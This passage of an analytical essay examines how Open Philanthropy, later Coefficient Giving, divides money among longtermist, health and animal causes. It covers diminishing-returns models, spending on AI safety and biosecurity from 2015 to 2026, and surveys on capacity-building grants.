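The last objection is that a funder using a single measure would turn down some rare, unusually good opportunities to help people. Open Philanthropy imagined dividing $100 million between hens and people. Each dollar spent on hens would improve 1,000 chicken-years, worth 5 human-years if a chicken counts for 0.5% of a human. Ordinary health charities would improve one human-year for $500. The funder then gets a chance to pay for a rare-disease treatment that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. This is 1,000 times better than the other ways to help people but only 40% as good as the work on hens, so a single measure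 would rule it out. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for accepting it.

Some of these objections justify spending more outside a foundation's favourite cause than others do. A foundation could get most of the practical benefits by spending a modest share of its money on other causes, and rare opportunities would require only occasional exceptions. The problem of units is a stronger reason for large shares, because it undermines the calculation that favoured concentrating money in one cause.

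In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky also argued from diminishing returns for splitting money among worldviews. He guessed that in causes like AI risk or farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money to divide among ten worldviews, and the first share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while giving one share to each does 5 + 9 = 14.

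But this argument works only when the worldviews are fairly close in value. On the same numbers, concentrating the money on the best worldview does more good once it is more than nine times as good as the rest, and Karnofsky acknowledged that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that diminishing returns were much more a reason to fund several causes within one worldview than to fund several worldviews. A committed longtermist would never think the next dollar should go to people alive today, because even a small chance of improving the future, or saving the money, would look better.

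### The plan of January 2018

The 2018 plan had three main buckets. One was longtermist. The other two were for benefits over a shorter period, either to humans alone or to animals as well. In a plain-language version of the plan, Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, the funders imagined each bucket as a different person with different values. The tentative allocations were:

- At least 50% of capital for longtermist giving.
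- About 10% for "straightforward charity", mainly the charities that GiveWell recommends.
- At least $50 million a year for work on policy.
- At least $50 million a year for scientific research.

The last two amounts were to continue for at least the next five years or so. Farm animal welfare would get a substantial allocation, but its size was undecided. Moskovitz and Tuna would make the final decision.

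Staff chose the 50% without a formula. They meant to consider how plausible each worldview was, how much good was at stake if it was right, and what a fair agreement between the imagined people would look like. Karnofsky had introduced the idea of such an agreement in 2016. People with different values, who don't yet know which of them will be rich, might agree that the rich one will fund the others' favourite causes until returns fall sharply. By his rule of thumb, the rich person would give up about half the good he could otherwise do by his own standards, and the others would benefit enormously. Good Ventures compared the agreement to friends buying lottery tickets and promising to split the winnings.

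The parties might also agree to send more money wherever opportunities turned out to be better than expected. The 2018 plan counted this in favour of longtermism, since AI seemed to make the present an unusually good time to affect the far future, and few other philanthropists were trying. Cotra later pointed out that it is difficult to establish what the parties expected beforehand. For example, the number of animals on factory farms is horrifying, but it is unclear whether it is more or less than people should have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution. She suggested letting such agreements govern perhaps a quarter of the money.

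The 10% for straightforward charity had a different basis. Karnofsky said that before he was so steeped in AI risk, he would have distrusted a foundation that gave nothing to obvious ways of helping the poor. He thought that less than 1% would clearly be too little and that, if other opportunities seemed likely to do far more good, more than half would clearly be too much.

The percentages referred to capital, which the foundation would spend over decades, so they did not set the budget for any one year. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported that the organisation had decided to hold more money in reserve for now. Longtermist work would probably get a large allocation eventually, but it had fewer projects ready to fund. A year's grants could therefore differ greatly from these percentages and still be consistent with the plan.

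### Broad work had no share of its own

The plan set aside money for each worldview, but not for individual causes within the longtermist bucket. Staff would judge every grant in that bucket by how much it improved the odds of a good long-term future. If AI grants did best by that standard, they could receive all of its money.

The plan still considered broad work. Besides AI and biosecurity, it suggested promoting peace between major powers, partly because this might reduce risks that nobody had identified yet. It also suggested improving how people make high-stakes decisions in general, including how governments and democracies work. But unlike health charities and animal welfare, these broad projects had to compete with the targeted ones.

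Open Philanthropy set aside money for policy and science mostly for practical reasons, rather than to protect broad work. It wanted to attract good advisers and gain experience in fields where philanthropists had done well before. Targeted grants could also use part of this money, because research on pandemics counted as science. Its largest policy programme at the time was criminal justice reform, which it kept partly because the results would come soon enough to learn from.

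Open Philanthropy could have treated broad work as a worldview. The disagreement between broad and targeted giving is partly about method, especially how far to trust a detailed forecast of one danger. A very similar disagreement led Open Philanthropy to give shorter-term giving its own bucket. Cotra came close to this idea in the 80,000 Hours interview, where she said she could seriously imagine adding economic growth as another worldview and noted that it did not clearly belong to either the longtermist or the shorter-term side. She was also drawn to improving civic institutions, but thought that probably should not be added.

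She also said that Open Philanthropy was moving away from three big worldviews towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each bucket and discuss less tangible qualities, such as how soon they could learn from results and how easily they might be fooling themselves. Considering those qualities could help a broad project with quick feedback, but would not guarantee it any money.

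### The last dollar

A funder also has to decide whether to make a grant now or save the money. Open Philanthropy decided by comparing each grant with its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it expects ever to make. Money saved today will eventually pay for something like that grant. In theory, the funder should make every grant that is more valuable than the last dollar and save the rest of its money.

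In 2015 the comparison was with cash transfers to the world's poorest people, because a foundation could give away billions that way at almost any time. Karnofsky (2016) set a higher standard in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. He imagined four ways that a much better use for billions of dollars might appear, such as AI coming to look imminent, with plenty of safety work to fund. He gave each an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so the last dollar is on average 1.7 times as good as those charities, even if it is worth nothing in every other case. Karnofsky called this a very rough way of thinking and had very low confidence in the conclusion.

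Under the 2018 plan, each bucket would have its own standard. For the longtermist bucket, Cotra looked for an equivalent of GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers and could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money without becoming much less effective. The field of AI safety was too small to fill this role. She chose biosecurity, where research is expensive and a funder could hire many scientists.

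The money would go towards responding faster to new pathogens. It might pay for stockpiles, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and equipment to detect and sequence a virus on the spot. At the time, it took several months to a year to develop a vaccine or antiviral and begin distributing it. Cotra's team thought heavy spending might cut this to a month or a few weeks.

The estimate assumes that humanity will eventually be able to do this anyway, and that the grants bring the date forward by several months or a year. If the capability arrives in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit is avoiding some fraction of one year's existential risk from biology. Cotra put the cost at roughly $200 trillion per world saved, a rate calculated by dividing billions of dollars by a very small reduction in risk. At that rate, $10 billion would lower the chance of losing the world by 1 in 20,000.

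Cotra considered this quite good, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output. She also meant the estimate to be conservative. In practice Open Philanthropy would spread the money over several causes, and it thought at the time that AI work was more cost-effective. The estimate was meant to show that Open Philanthropy could put all the money to reasonable use in the longtermist bucket if it had to. It did not change how fast Open Philanthropy spent, because the organization was still struggling to find enough longtermist grants.

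It does support that modest conclusion, but the number depends heavily on the yearly risk from biology, which nobody can measure. If that risk is ten times smaller than the team assumed, saving a world costs ten times as much.

The bar is also hard to apply to broad work, although it isn't especially high. At $200 trillion per world, a $1 million forecasting platform would have to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 200 million. Perhaps it would, but it might help in a dozen ways, and nobody could estimate most of them. The vaccine research would help in one way, which a researcher can at least put numbers on.

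### Setting the bar in practice

Late in 2022 Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar for longtermist grants quickly, because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen and the collapse of funders linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had left more projects looking for money. The fall in the stock market also affected its health funding. It had tentatively planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities $500 million that year but gave $350 million.

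Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, and staff ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by the FTX funders. To compare two grants, they asked which they would choose if they could make only one. They then worked out how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the funding bar to fit that budget. Open Philanthropy reported in January 2023 that about 40% of its past longtermist spending would have met the bar outright, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions.

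For planning, staff assumed that longtermist work would eventually receive 30–50% of all available funding, down from at least 50% in the 2018 plan. They called the new estimate conservative and said the share might turn out higher.

Karnofsky agreed that comparing a grant's value per dollar with that of the last dollar would be better in theory. He had tried it, and seen others try, but had never trusted the results enough to overrule less formal judgement. Staff therefore used the last dollar more as a way of thinking than as a number to apply to each grant. In practice, the cutoff for funding depended on the budget and on intuitions about which grants were better.

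### How quickly do returns diminish?

When causes share a bucket, the split depends heavily on how fast each one runs out of good grants. In an invented example, AI has a weight of 4, and biosecurity and broad work each have a weight of 1. These weights mean that if all three causes had received the same amount so far, the next dollar would do four times as much good in AI as in either of the others.

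If returns are constant, so that a dollar always does 4 units of good in AI work and 1 unit elsewhere, each dollar moved to AI work gains 3 units. The funder therefore gives AI work the whole budget.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a cause's money adds the same amount of good. The next dollar then does good equal to the cause's weight divided by the money it already has. A funder should keep moving money until the next dollar does equally well everywhere:

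4 ÷ AI = 1 ÷ biosecurity = 1 ÷ broad work

AI must therefore get four times as much as each of the other two causes. That gives AI four-sixths of the money, or about 67%, and each of the others one-sixth, or about 17%.

Economists often use a number, η (eta), to measure how steeply returns fall. Returns are constant at η = 0 and logarithmic at η = 1, with many curves in between. The good done by the next dollar given to a cause equals the cause's weight divided by xᵑ, where x is the money it already has. When η is above 0, the best split gives each cause money in proportion to its weight raised to the power 1/η.

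Open Philanthropy has used more than one curve. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with η = 0.375, and that more recently it treated grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good gives an η of about 0.7. With the same weights throughout, the results are:

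| Returns | η | AI | Biosecurity | Broad work | Spending if the funder halves its bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | No limit |
| The GiveWell model | 0.375 | 95% | 2% | 2% | 6.3 times as much |
| Ten times the money, twice the good | 0.7 | 78% | 11% | 11% | 2.7 times as much |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 67% | 17% | 17% | Twice as much |

Three curves that Open Philanthropy or its staff have used would imply shares for broad work ranging from 2% to 17%, even if funders agreed on how important AI is. Not all of the curves were meant for these causes. GiveWell's describes global health, where there is far more room to spend. Still, the split depends on the curve a funder chooses as well as on the weights.

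The last column of the table suggests a way to find the right curve, which is to estimate how much a funder could spend in total if it accepted grants half as good per dollar as its current minimum. If its total spending could double, returns are roughly logarithmic, and if it could grow sixfold, returns diminish much more slowly. The EA Forum post gives the mathematics, assuming that the funder takes the best opportunities first and that their quality follows a power law, with a few excellent ones and many poor ones.

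There is also a theoretical argument for the logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers a field with many separate problems, some far harder than others. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and all are equally valuable to solve. The first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same amount of good.

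Cotton-Barratt warns that this can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters much more than the others. AI safety was near its beginning in 2016, and some of its researchers hope for such a discovery. Returns can also fall more slowly if people work on every problem at once instead of choosing well. In one of his examples with 100 problems, doubling the spending cut the value of the next dollar by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 on a logarithmic curve.

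Evidence from actual grants would be better, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 ranking provides some. Counting the grants that passed conditionally, as well as those that passed outright, raised the qualifying share of past spending from 40% to 70%, or 1.75 times as much money. If the weakest conditional grants were half as good per dollar as the weakest outright passes, returns diminished slightly faster than logarithmically. If they were 90% as good, returns barely diminished. The ranking can't settle this because it shows only the order of the grants, not how much better one is than another.

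To fix the curve, staff would have to estimate those gaps separately for each cause and later check whether the larger grants had achieved proportionally more. They would also need to include projects they had rejected or never looked for. A cause that nobody has explored has few grants in the ranking, so it may wrongly appear to have few good projects left to fund.

A funder should also account for what others spend. Under the logarithmic split, a funder with $600 million divides it into $400 million, $100 million and $100 million. If others already spend $100 million on the same broad projects, the funder should add only about $17 million to them. If others spend $120 million, it should add nothing. Ord's point that broad work already gets far more money is therefore a reason against funding a forecasting project only if that money pays for work that serves the same purpose.

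### Building organisations instead of comparing grants

By 2026 Coefficient Giving was focusing less on comparisons like these. Berger wrote that it had historically worked in a "marginalist" way, trying to make the next dollar do equal good within each cause and sometimes across causes. There were still more good opportunities than money, and some budgets could grow only if others shrank. But nearly every fund had a larger budget that year, and he wanted staff to think more about ambitious goals.

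His reason was that many of the best grants did not exist until staff at the funder helped create them, by recruiting a founder or more or less starting an organisation themselves. These grants were far better than the minimum standard. Comparing only the grants available today misses such opportunities.

A new organisation that can use a lot of money well makes returns to its cause diminish more slowly, so a funder has to allocate staff time as well as money. If most of the people who can build organisations work on AI, there will be more good AI grants to make next year, and AI will then get more money even if the funder compares the causes fairly. Broad work could benefit in the same way, but only if someone has the job of building it up.

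Berger saw drawbacks to the change. Helping to start an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first, and it takes time that could go to larger grants to existing ones. He accepted that AI giving might therefore not rise dramatically in 2026. He also worried that staff with grand plans would begin to treat grantees almost as subcontractors. An advantage of the older approach was that a funder didn't need to agree with a grantee's strategy, as long as the project cleared the bar.

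## How much has Open Philanthropy spent on each?

Open Philanthropy committed $351 million to AI in 2025, more than five times the $65 million it committed to biosecurity. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. These figures come from a series it published in September 2026, which goes back only to 2024. For earlier years, readers have to piece the split together from annual reviews, public lists of grants and outsiders' estimates. None of these sources has a separate category for broad work, and the closest is capacity building.

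### From 2015 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's AI giving started small. In August 2015 it gave the Future of Life Institute $1.2 million, much less than Musk's gift earlier that year. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records the grant.

The annual reviews that followed give totals but do not break them down by cause. Karnofsky reported well over $100 million of grants in 2018 across AI, biosecurity, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and effective altruism, plus about $70 million for GiveWell's top charities and related grants. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* gives a total of over $200 million for 2019. Both reviews describe biosecurity as a programme in transition because its new head, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, did not arrive until April 2019, so biosecurity is unlikely to have taken a large part of either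 total.

The public grants database gives a better idea of AI spending. AI received about $31 million a year on average from 2015 to 2021, or roughly $215 million in total, in 2020 dollars. These estimates are based on an EA Forum post, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, which added up the 107 grants listed under AI on the funder's website for each year and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals. The line rises by about $9.3 million a year and reaches $105 million in 2025, or about $96 million after removing the inflation the post assumed. Following it back seven years to 2018, the middle of the period, gives about $31 million, which is also the yearly average because a line fitted in this way always passes through the average. The line is a poor guide to any single year, since it accounts for only about 42% of the variation.

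About a quarter of that was a single grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Karnofsky counted the grant in his review of 2018, but Good Ventures dates it to January 2019. Spread evenly over its term, it comes to $11 million a year. A chart of AI spending will therefore show a large jump in 2018, a large jump in 2019 or no large jump, depending on how the grant is counted.

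*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the same forum updated in January 2025, reports that the careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That is less than the Georgetown grant alone, so the estimate cannot have counted the whole grant in that year.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy spent about as much on capacity building as on AI. Its published grants for that year include at least $72 million labelled as AI risk and at least $72 million labelled as growing the longtermist part of the effective altruism community. For 2023, the *Overview* puts AI safety grants at about $46 million. It also gives a total of $336 million since 2017, about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given to all causes.

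Open Philanthropy wrote in its review of 2023 that its total giving had passed $750 million a year but that its catastrophic-risk grants had not increased much yet. The growth that year was mainly in staff. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years if it could find enough good grants without lowering its standards. It estimated that the supply of such grants had been growing by about 50% a year.

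### From 2024 to 2026

Combined spending on AI and biosecurity more than doubled, from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving attributes $168 million of the 2024 total to AI and $30 million to biosecurity. Its AI figures include field-building, meaning capacity building specific to AI.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Cross-cutting capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million in one known grant | No figure | No figure | Longterm Wiki |
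| 2019 | $55 million in one grant, which the funder's own review counts in 2018 | No figure | No figure | Good Ventures |
| 2015–2021, yearly average | About $31 million, in 2020 dollars | No figure | No figure | Worked out from *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* |
| 2022 | At least $72 million | No figure | At least $72 million | Sum of grants that Open Philanthropy published |
| 2023 | About $46 million | No figure | No figure | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
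| 2024 | $168 million, with field-building | $30 million | Partly under AI | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million, with field-building | $65 million | Partly under AI | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the full year, with field-building | Over $150 million by September | Partly under AI | Coefficient Giving |

Only the last three rows form a consistent series. The apparent increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 arises largely because the 2023 figure excludes most field-building.

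In the consistent series, AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. The 2026 figures give a ratio of about 6.7, but the AI figure is a forecast for the whole year, while the biosecurity total stops in September. If biosecurity grants continued at the pace of the first eight months, they would reach about $225 million for the year, and the ratio would be about 4.4.

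AI received about 85% of the two causes' combined money in both complete years, 2024 and 2025. The gap between the two budgets grew from $138 million to $286 million because both roughly doubled and AI's was already much larger.

AI spending jumped in 2025 partly because Open Philanthropy was trying to catch up. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, about half of it for better tests of what AI agents can do, and that this was too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier technical grants. Staff had also been slow to see that better AI systems were making the research more productive. Open Philanthropy then invited researchers to apply for at least $40 million. By the end of 2025 it had committed $157 million to technical safety in more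 than 200 grants, according to Berger's letter of March 2026.

Despite Berger's caution about how fast AI giving would grow in 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It had also made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million, counting from its beginnings, in that one calendar year. It named several of its recent AI grants:

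- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research. This was its largest AI safety grant ever.
- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress. This was more than double its support over the previous four years.
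- An initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved it 12 days after their first conversation about it.

The Resolution grant is larger than everything Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety in 2025. The first three grants total nearly $300 million, which would be almost a third of $1 billion in annual commitments, but recipients will spend much of that money in later years. The Redwood grant averages about $35 million a year over its term, and the Epoch grant about $23 million. A billion dollars committed in 2026 would therefore fund less than a billion dollars of AI safety work that year, and lower commitments in 2027 would not necessarily mean that the field was shrinking.

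### Why published AI totals disagree

Published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI spending in 2024 range from $46 million to $168 million, mainly because they count different things. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders, gives a still wider count for 2025 that includes the public grants of both the AI fund and the fund for work that cuts across catastrophic risks.

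| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | Berger |
| An outside estimate of AI safety grants | $63.6 million | No figure | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Public grants of the AI and cross-cutting funds | No figure | $400 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

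The $46 million in the first row is for technical research in 2024. It is a different figure from the *Overview*'s $46 million, which is for AI safety grants of all kinds in 2023.

Subtracting the first row from the third leaves $122 million for security and field-building in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. These remainders are approximate because Berger's two reports and the later series may divide the work slightly differently. Technical research was only about 27% of the AI total in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Most of the 2024 remainder was probably field-building, because Berger wrote that security work had lacked a clear owner inside the organisation in recent years.

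Whether Coefficient Giving's AI series includes policy grants is unclear. Open Philanthropy had a team for AI governance and policy, which invited proposals on six subjects in 2024, but Coefficient Giving's description of the series mentions only technical safety, security and field-building. If the series leaves policy out, AI received more than $351 million in 2025, and the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding was higher than 5.4.

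Some money never appears in the public record. Berger called the grants database "increasingly inaccurate" as a picture of the organisation's work, mainly because it generally leaves out grants that staff advise on for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and roughly a fifth in 2025. Other grants appear months late or without an amount. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's database listed a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity without an amount, so totals calculated from the database exclude it.

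The way grants are labelled also makes them harder to count. The downloadable copy of the database once had only three grants under AI, so *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* took its 107 from the website instead. Similar grants can also be listed under different headings. In 2025 the database listed $1.6 million for the London Initiative for Safe AI and $77,000 for research scholarships at AI Safety Argentina under capacity building, but a leadership training programme at Speculative Technologies under AI. In 2023 the *Overview* found support for a training programme for AI safety researchers among the AI grants.

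### Moving field-building out of AI

The largest choice is how to classify the $194 million that AI received in 2025 for purposes other than technical research. The next table divides that year's $416 million between AI, biosecurity and capacity building in three ways.

| Treatment of the $194 million | AI | Biosecurity | Capacity building |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it stays under AI | 84% | 16% | 0% |
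| Half of it moves to capacity building | 61% | 16% | 23% |
| All of it moves to capacity building | 38% | 16% | 47% |

The AI share of the same grants ranges from 84% to 38%, depending on how one classifies them. For 2024, the range is wider, from 85% to 23%. A critic could use the first row to argue that the funder cares about little except AI, while a defender could use the last row and describe nearly half of the money as an investment in people.

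The last row moves too much money out of AI work. The $194 million includes security grants, such as work to stop thieves from stealing an AI model, which are AI work on any definition. Much of the field-building, such as a course that trains only AI safety researchers, is also AI work by its route to impact. Only grants like a fellowship whose members are free to choose among several risks should be moved. The published totals do not separate the two kinds, so AI's share is between 38% and 84%, and probably nearer the top.

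Coefficient Giving also has a fund for cross-cutting work outside the AI series, which has made more than 250 grants worth more than $400 million. Adding this sum to the other totals could count some grants twice, because the funder does not state how many of them it has already counted as AI field-building. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counted all the fund's public grants for 2025 as AI safety. Its total of $400 million for 226 grants is therefore probably a little too high for AI in the strict sense, though it would also miss any AI grants that were never made public.

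The problem already existed in 2022, when Open Philanthropy granted about $72 million each to AI and community growth. If community growth counts as AI work, the AI total doubles. If it counts as broad work, Open Philanthropy was spending as much on broad work as on AI at a time when many people already thought of it as an AI funder.

### Did AI take money from other risks?

*Historical EA funding data* (Jacco Rubens, 2025) is the most useful outside compilation for this question. Rubens combined the grants databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, which include the Long-Term Future Fund. He added summary figures for Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal welfare organisations. Open Philanthropy often gives money that another of these organisations then passes on, so he removed grants that appeared twice. He also converted all amounts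 to 2025 dollars. For 2025, he estimated how much of the year each database covered and scaled up the totals to a full year. For example, GiveWell's database looked complete to the end of June, so he doubled its first-half total.

Rubens first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022, and that money for AI and other longtermist work was reducing what global health received. One reader then noted that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its catastrophic-risk spending for 2025, and another that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, about $155 million more than his estimate. Rubens added the missing amounts, along with figures for two other donor organisations, and withdrew the conclusion that total funding was declining. He warned that the revised totals for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable with those for earlier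 years, because only the revised totals include unpublished grants.

New grants take time to appear in public databases, so charts made from them nearly always understate recent spending, and a fall in the last year or two may not be real. The error he corrected was large enough to reverse the trend.

A reader then asked whether AI had displaced all other longtermist causes. Rubens did what he called a "super quick" check of Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other long-term risks was about the same as over the previous five years or so. The extra AI money had therefore either added to total spending or come from causes outside catastrophic risk, such as global health.

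Coefficient Giving's later series also supports the finding, since its biosecurity spending more than doubled in 2025 while AI spending was growing. But the finding is limited, because Rubens used only Open Philanthropy's grants and mostly its own categories, and he had no good figures for the most recent year. Another reader found the result hard to reconcile with other evidence, because several organisations that study catastrophic risks in general had shrunk. Both could be true, because a steady total can go to different recipients. More importantly, steady spending does not show that AI work took no money from the other risks. Without its AI expansion, Open Philanthropy might have spent more on them, and a list of past grants cannot show whether it would have.

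### Newer compilations

Rubens now directs readers to a newer website, the *EA Grants Database* (2026). A script collects the grants that major effective altruist funders publish and can update the site in seconds, so its figures should not go out of date as his did. Soon after the launch, a user noticed that the database listed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own site had some, and the developer fixed this. The database's totals will still be too low wherever a funder keeps a grant private or publishes it without an amount.

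The best recent estimate of how Coefficient Giving divides its money among all causes comes from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo for a meeting of organisations that raise money for effective charities. The memo estimates that in 2025 roughly 50% went to catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animal welfare, with 5% hard to classify. Moore calls this a rough look and used an AI model to help sort the spending.

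The 50% happens to match the 2018 plan's minimum for longtermist giving, but that minimum was a share of capital. By Coefficient Giving's count, AI alone received about a third of the year's money. The *Overview*, which counted more narrowly, put AI's share at about 12% for the years since 2017. Even technical safety research alone received about 16% of the total in 2025.

Moore's totals sometimes differ from the funder's. In the memo, Moore describes giving as stable at about $650 million a year from 2022 until it rose to about $1 billion in 2025, but Open Philanthropy reported more than $750 million a year in its review of 2023. Moore does not explain the difference, which is larger than the biosecurity budget for 2025.

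Moore's 50% of $1 billion is $500 million, and the AI and biosecurity series account for $416 million of it. The remaining roughly $84 million would have to cover whatever the series leave out, such as forecasting, cross-cutting grants and perhaps AI policy. If the share were 45% or 55% instead, the remainder would be about $34 million or $134 million.

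## Is spending on people, forecasting and institutions still broad?

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team once recruited people for several longtermist causes, but now works mostly on AI. The funder closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026. Its newer fund for science, policy and economic growth helps in many ways, but Coefficient Giving justifies it mainly by nearer-term benefits such as better health and living standards.

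### One programme under three names

Open Philanthropy first called the programme Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Claire Zabel took it over in early 2019 from Beckstead, who had been running it part-time. In her 2022 update, Zabel described its goal as enlarging and supporting the pool of people able to work on longtermist priorities, such as reducing existential risk. The team funded careers advice, scholarships, university courses and similar projects rather than working on those risks directly. Its commitments grew from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021.

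By October 2023, when staff answered public questions in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, the programme was called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Its stated aim had changed more than its grants. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, a programme page from spring 2024, gives the aim as increasing the number of people trying to prevent catastrophic events. That now includes people who worry about a pandemic only for the sake of those alive today. But the team still offered money for career changes and new university courses, as it had under the old name.

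After the November 2025 renaming, the programme's work came under the cross-cutting fund, Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Coefficient Giving still uses the fund to support projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, though Good Ventures has withdrawn from some community grants. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy credited the programme with more than 1,270 grants and $440 million. The fund's totals are about 250 grants and $400 million. The average grant is about $350,000 in the first count and $1.6 million in the second, so the two counts can't cover the same grants and can't be used to measure growth.

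Two calls for proposals replaced the single call for outreach projects that dated from 2021, according to *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism*, the Depression Center's copy of one of the new calls. The first is *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*. The other, which CSDE (2026) advertised to researchers at the University of Washington, covers effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and several other subjects, so someone planning a general course on catastrophic risks can still apply.

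The largest change was in what the team funded. In 2022 Zabel listed recruitment specifically for AI safety as one of several activities that might expand, alongside teaching people to reason better and translating material into other languages. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), her colleague Asya Bergal described the team as "mostly focused on AI". The team had 11 staff, by her count a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking capacity, and had given away more than $150 million in 2025. Her description supports an estimate near the top of the 38–84% range for AI's share of the 2025 AI and biosecurity money.

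### Asking people what influenced them

Bergal justifies these grants by a multiplier effect. If someone persuades an equally talented friend to make a career of safety work, that career will usually be worth more than the little safety work she could have done herself in the same time. This holds only if the friend wouldn't have chosen the career anyway, so the team has twice asked people how they came to their careers.

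Open Philanthropy ran the first survey, by invitation only, between September and November 2020. Advisers in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and community building nominated people whose careers they thought especially valuable. As a rough test, Open Philanthropy asked the advisers whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. The survey took perhaps three hours, and each respondent could take $200 or direct it to a charity.

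Advisers then gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career, so one person with a weight of 50 counted as much as two with weights of 25. Staff kept the weights private and stressed that they were guesses. The respondents were also unusual in their education. According to Open Philanthropy, 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities, and 68% had studied science, engineering or a related subject.

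In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose reported how respondents divided the credit for their impact among 34 organisations, writings and groups. Organisations received 60–70%, writings 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. In a different question that also let respondents credit individuals they had talked to, those individuals received about 30%. The influences that did well on every measure included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, student and local groups, and the writings of Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40–55% of the credit given to effective altruism groups.

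Rose and Zabel had thought that a few projects might have over 100 times as much influence as the rest. The differences were much smaller, which favours funding a range of projects over putting all the money into one or two.

The team ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023, this time asking them to name their four most important influences without prompting. Bergal reports that 60% named something the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%.

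### What the answers can show

The survey results are good evidence that the programmes reached people the funder wanted to reach, and fair evidence of which programmes those people remember as important. They can't show how often the programmes succeeded because, as Rose acknowledged, the survey consisted mainly of success stories. It missed nearly everyone who tried this kind of work and left, or was put off by a student group.

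They also can't show what would have happened without the grants. Suppose that 60 out of 100 safety researchers credit a student group. All 60 could honestly give that answer whether the group changed 50 of their careers or changed only ten and gave the other 50 a place to discuss plans they already had.

The choice of respondents also causes problems. Some of the 2020 advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. The 2023 team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and people may have thought of projects that Open Philanthropy supported because Open Philanthropy was asking. Bergal says the team tries to correct for this. Choosing respondents this way also biases the results against unfamiliar causes, because someone who took up nuclear policy could appear in the 2020 results only if one of the chosen advisers knew and valued their work.

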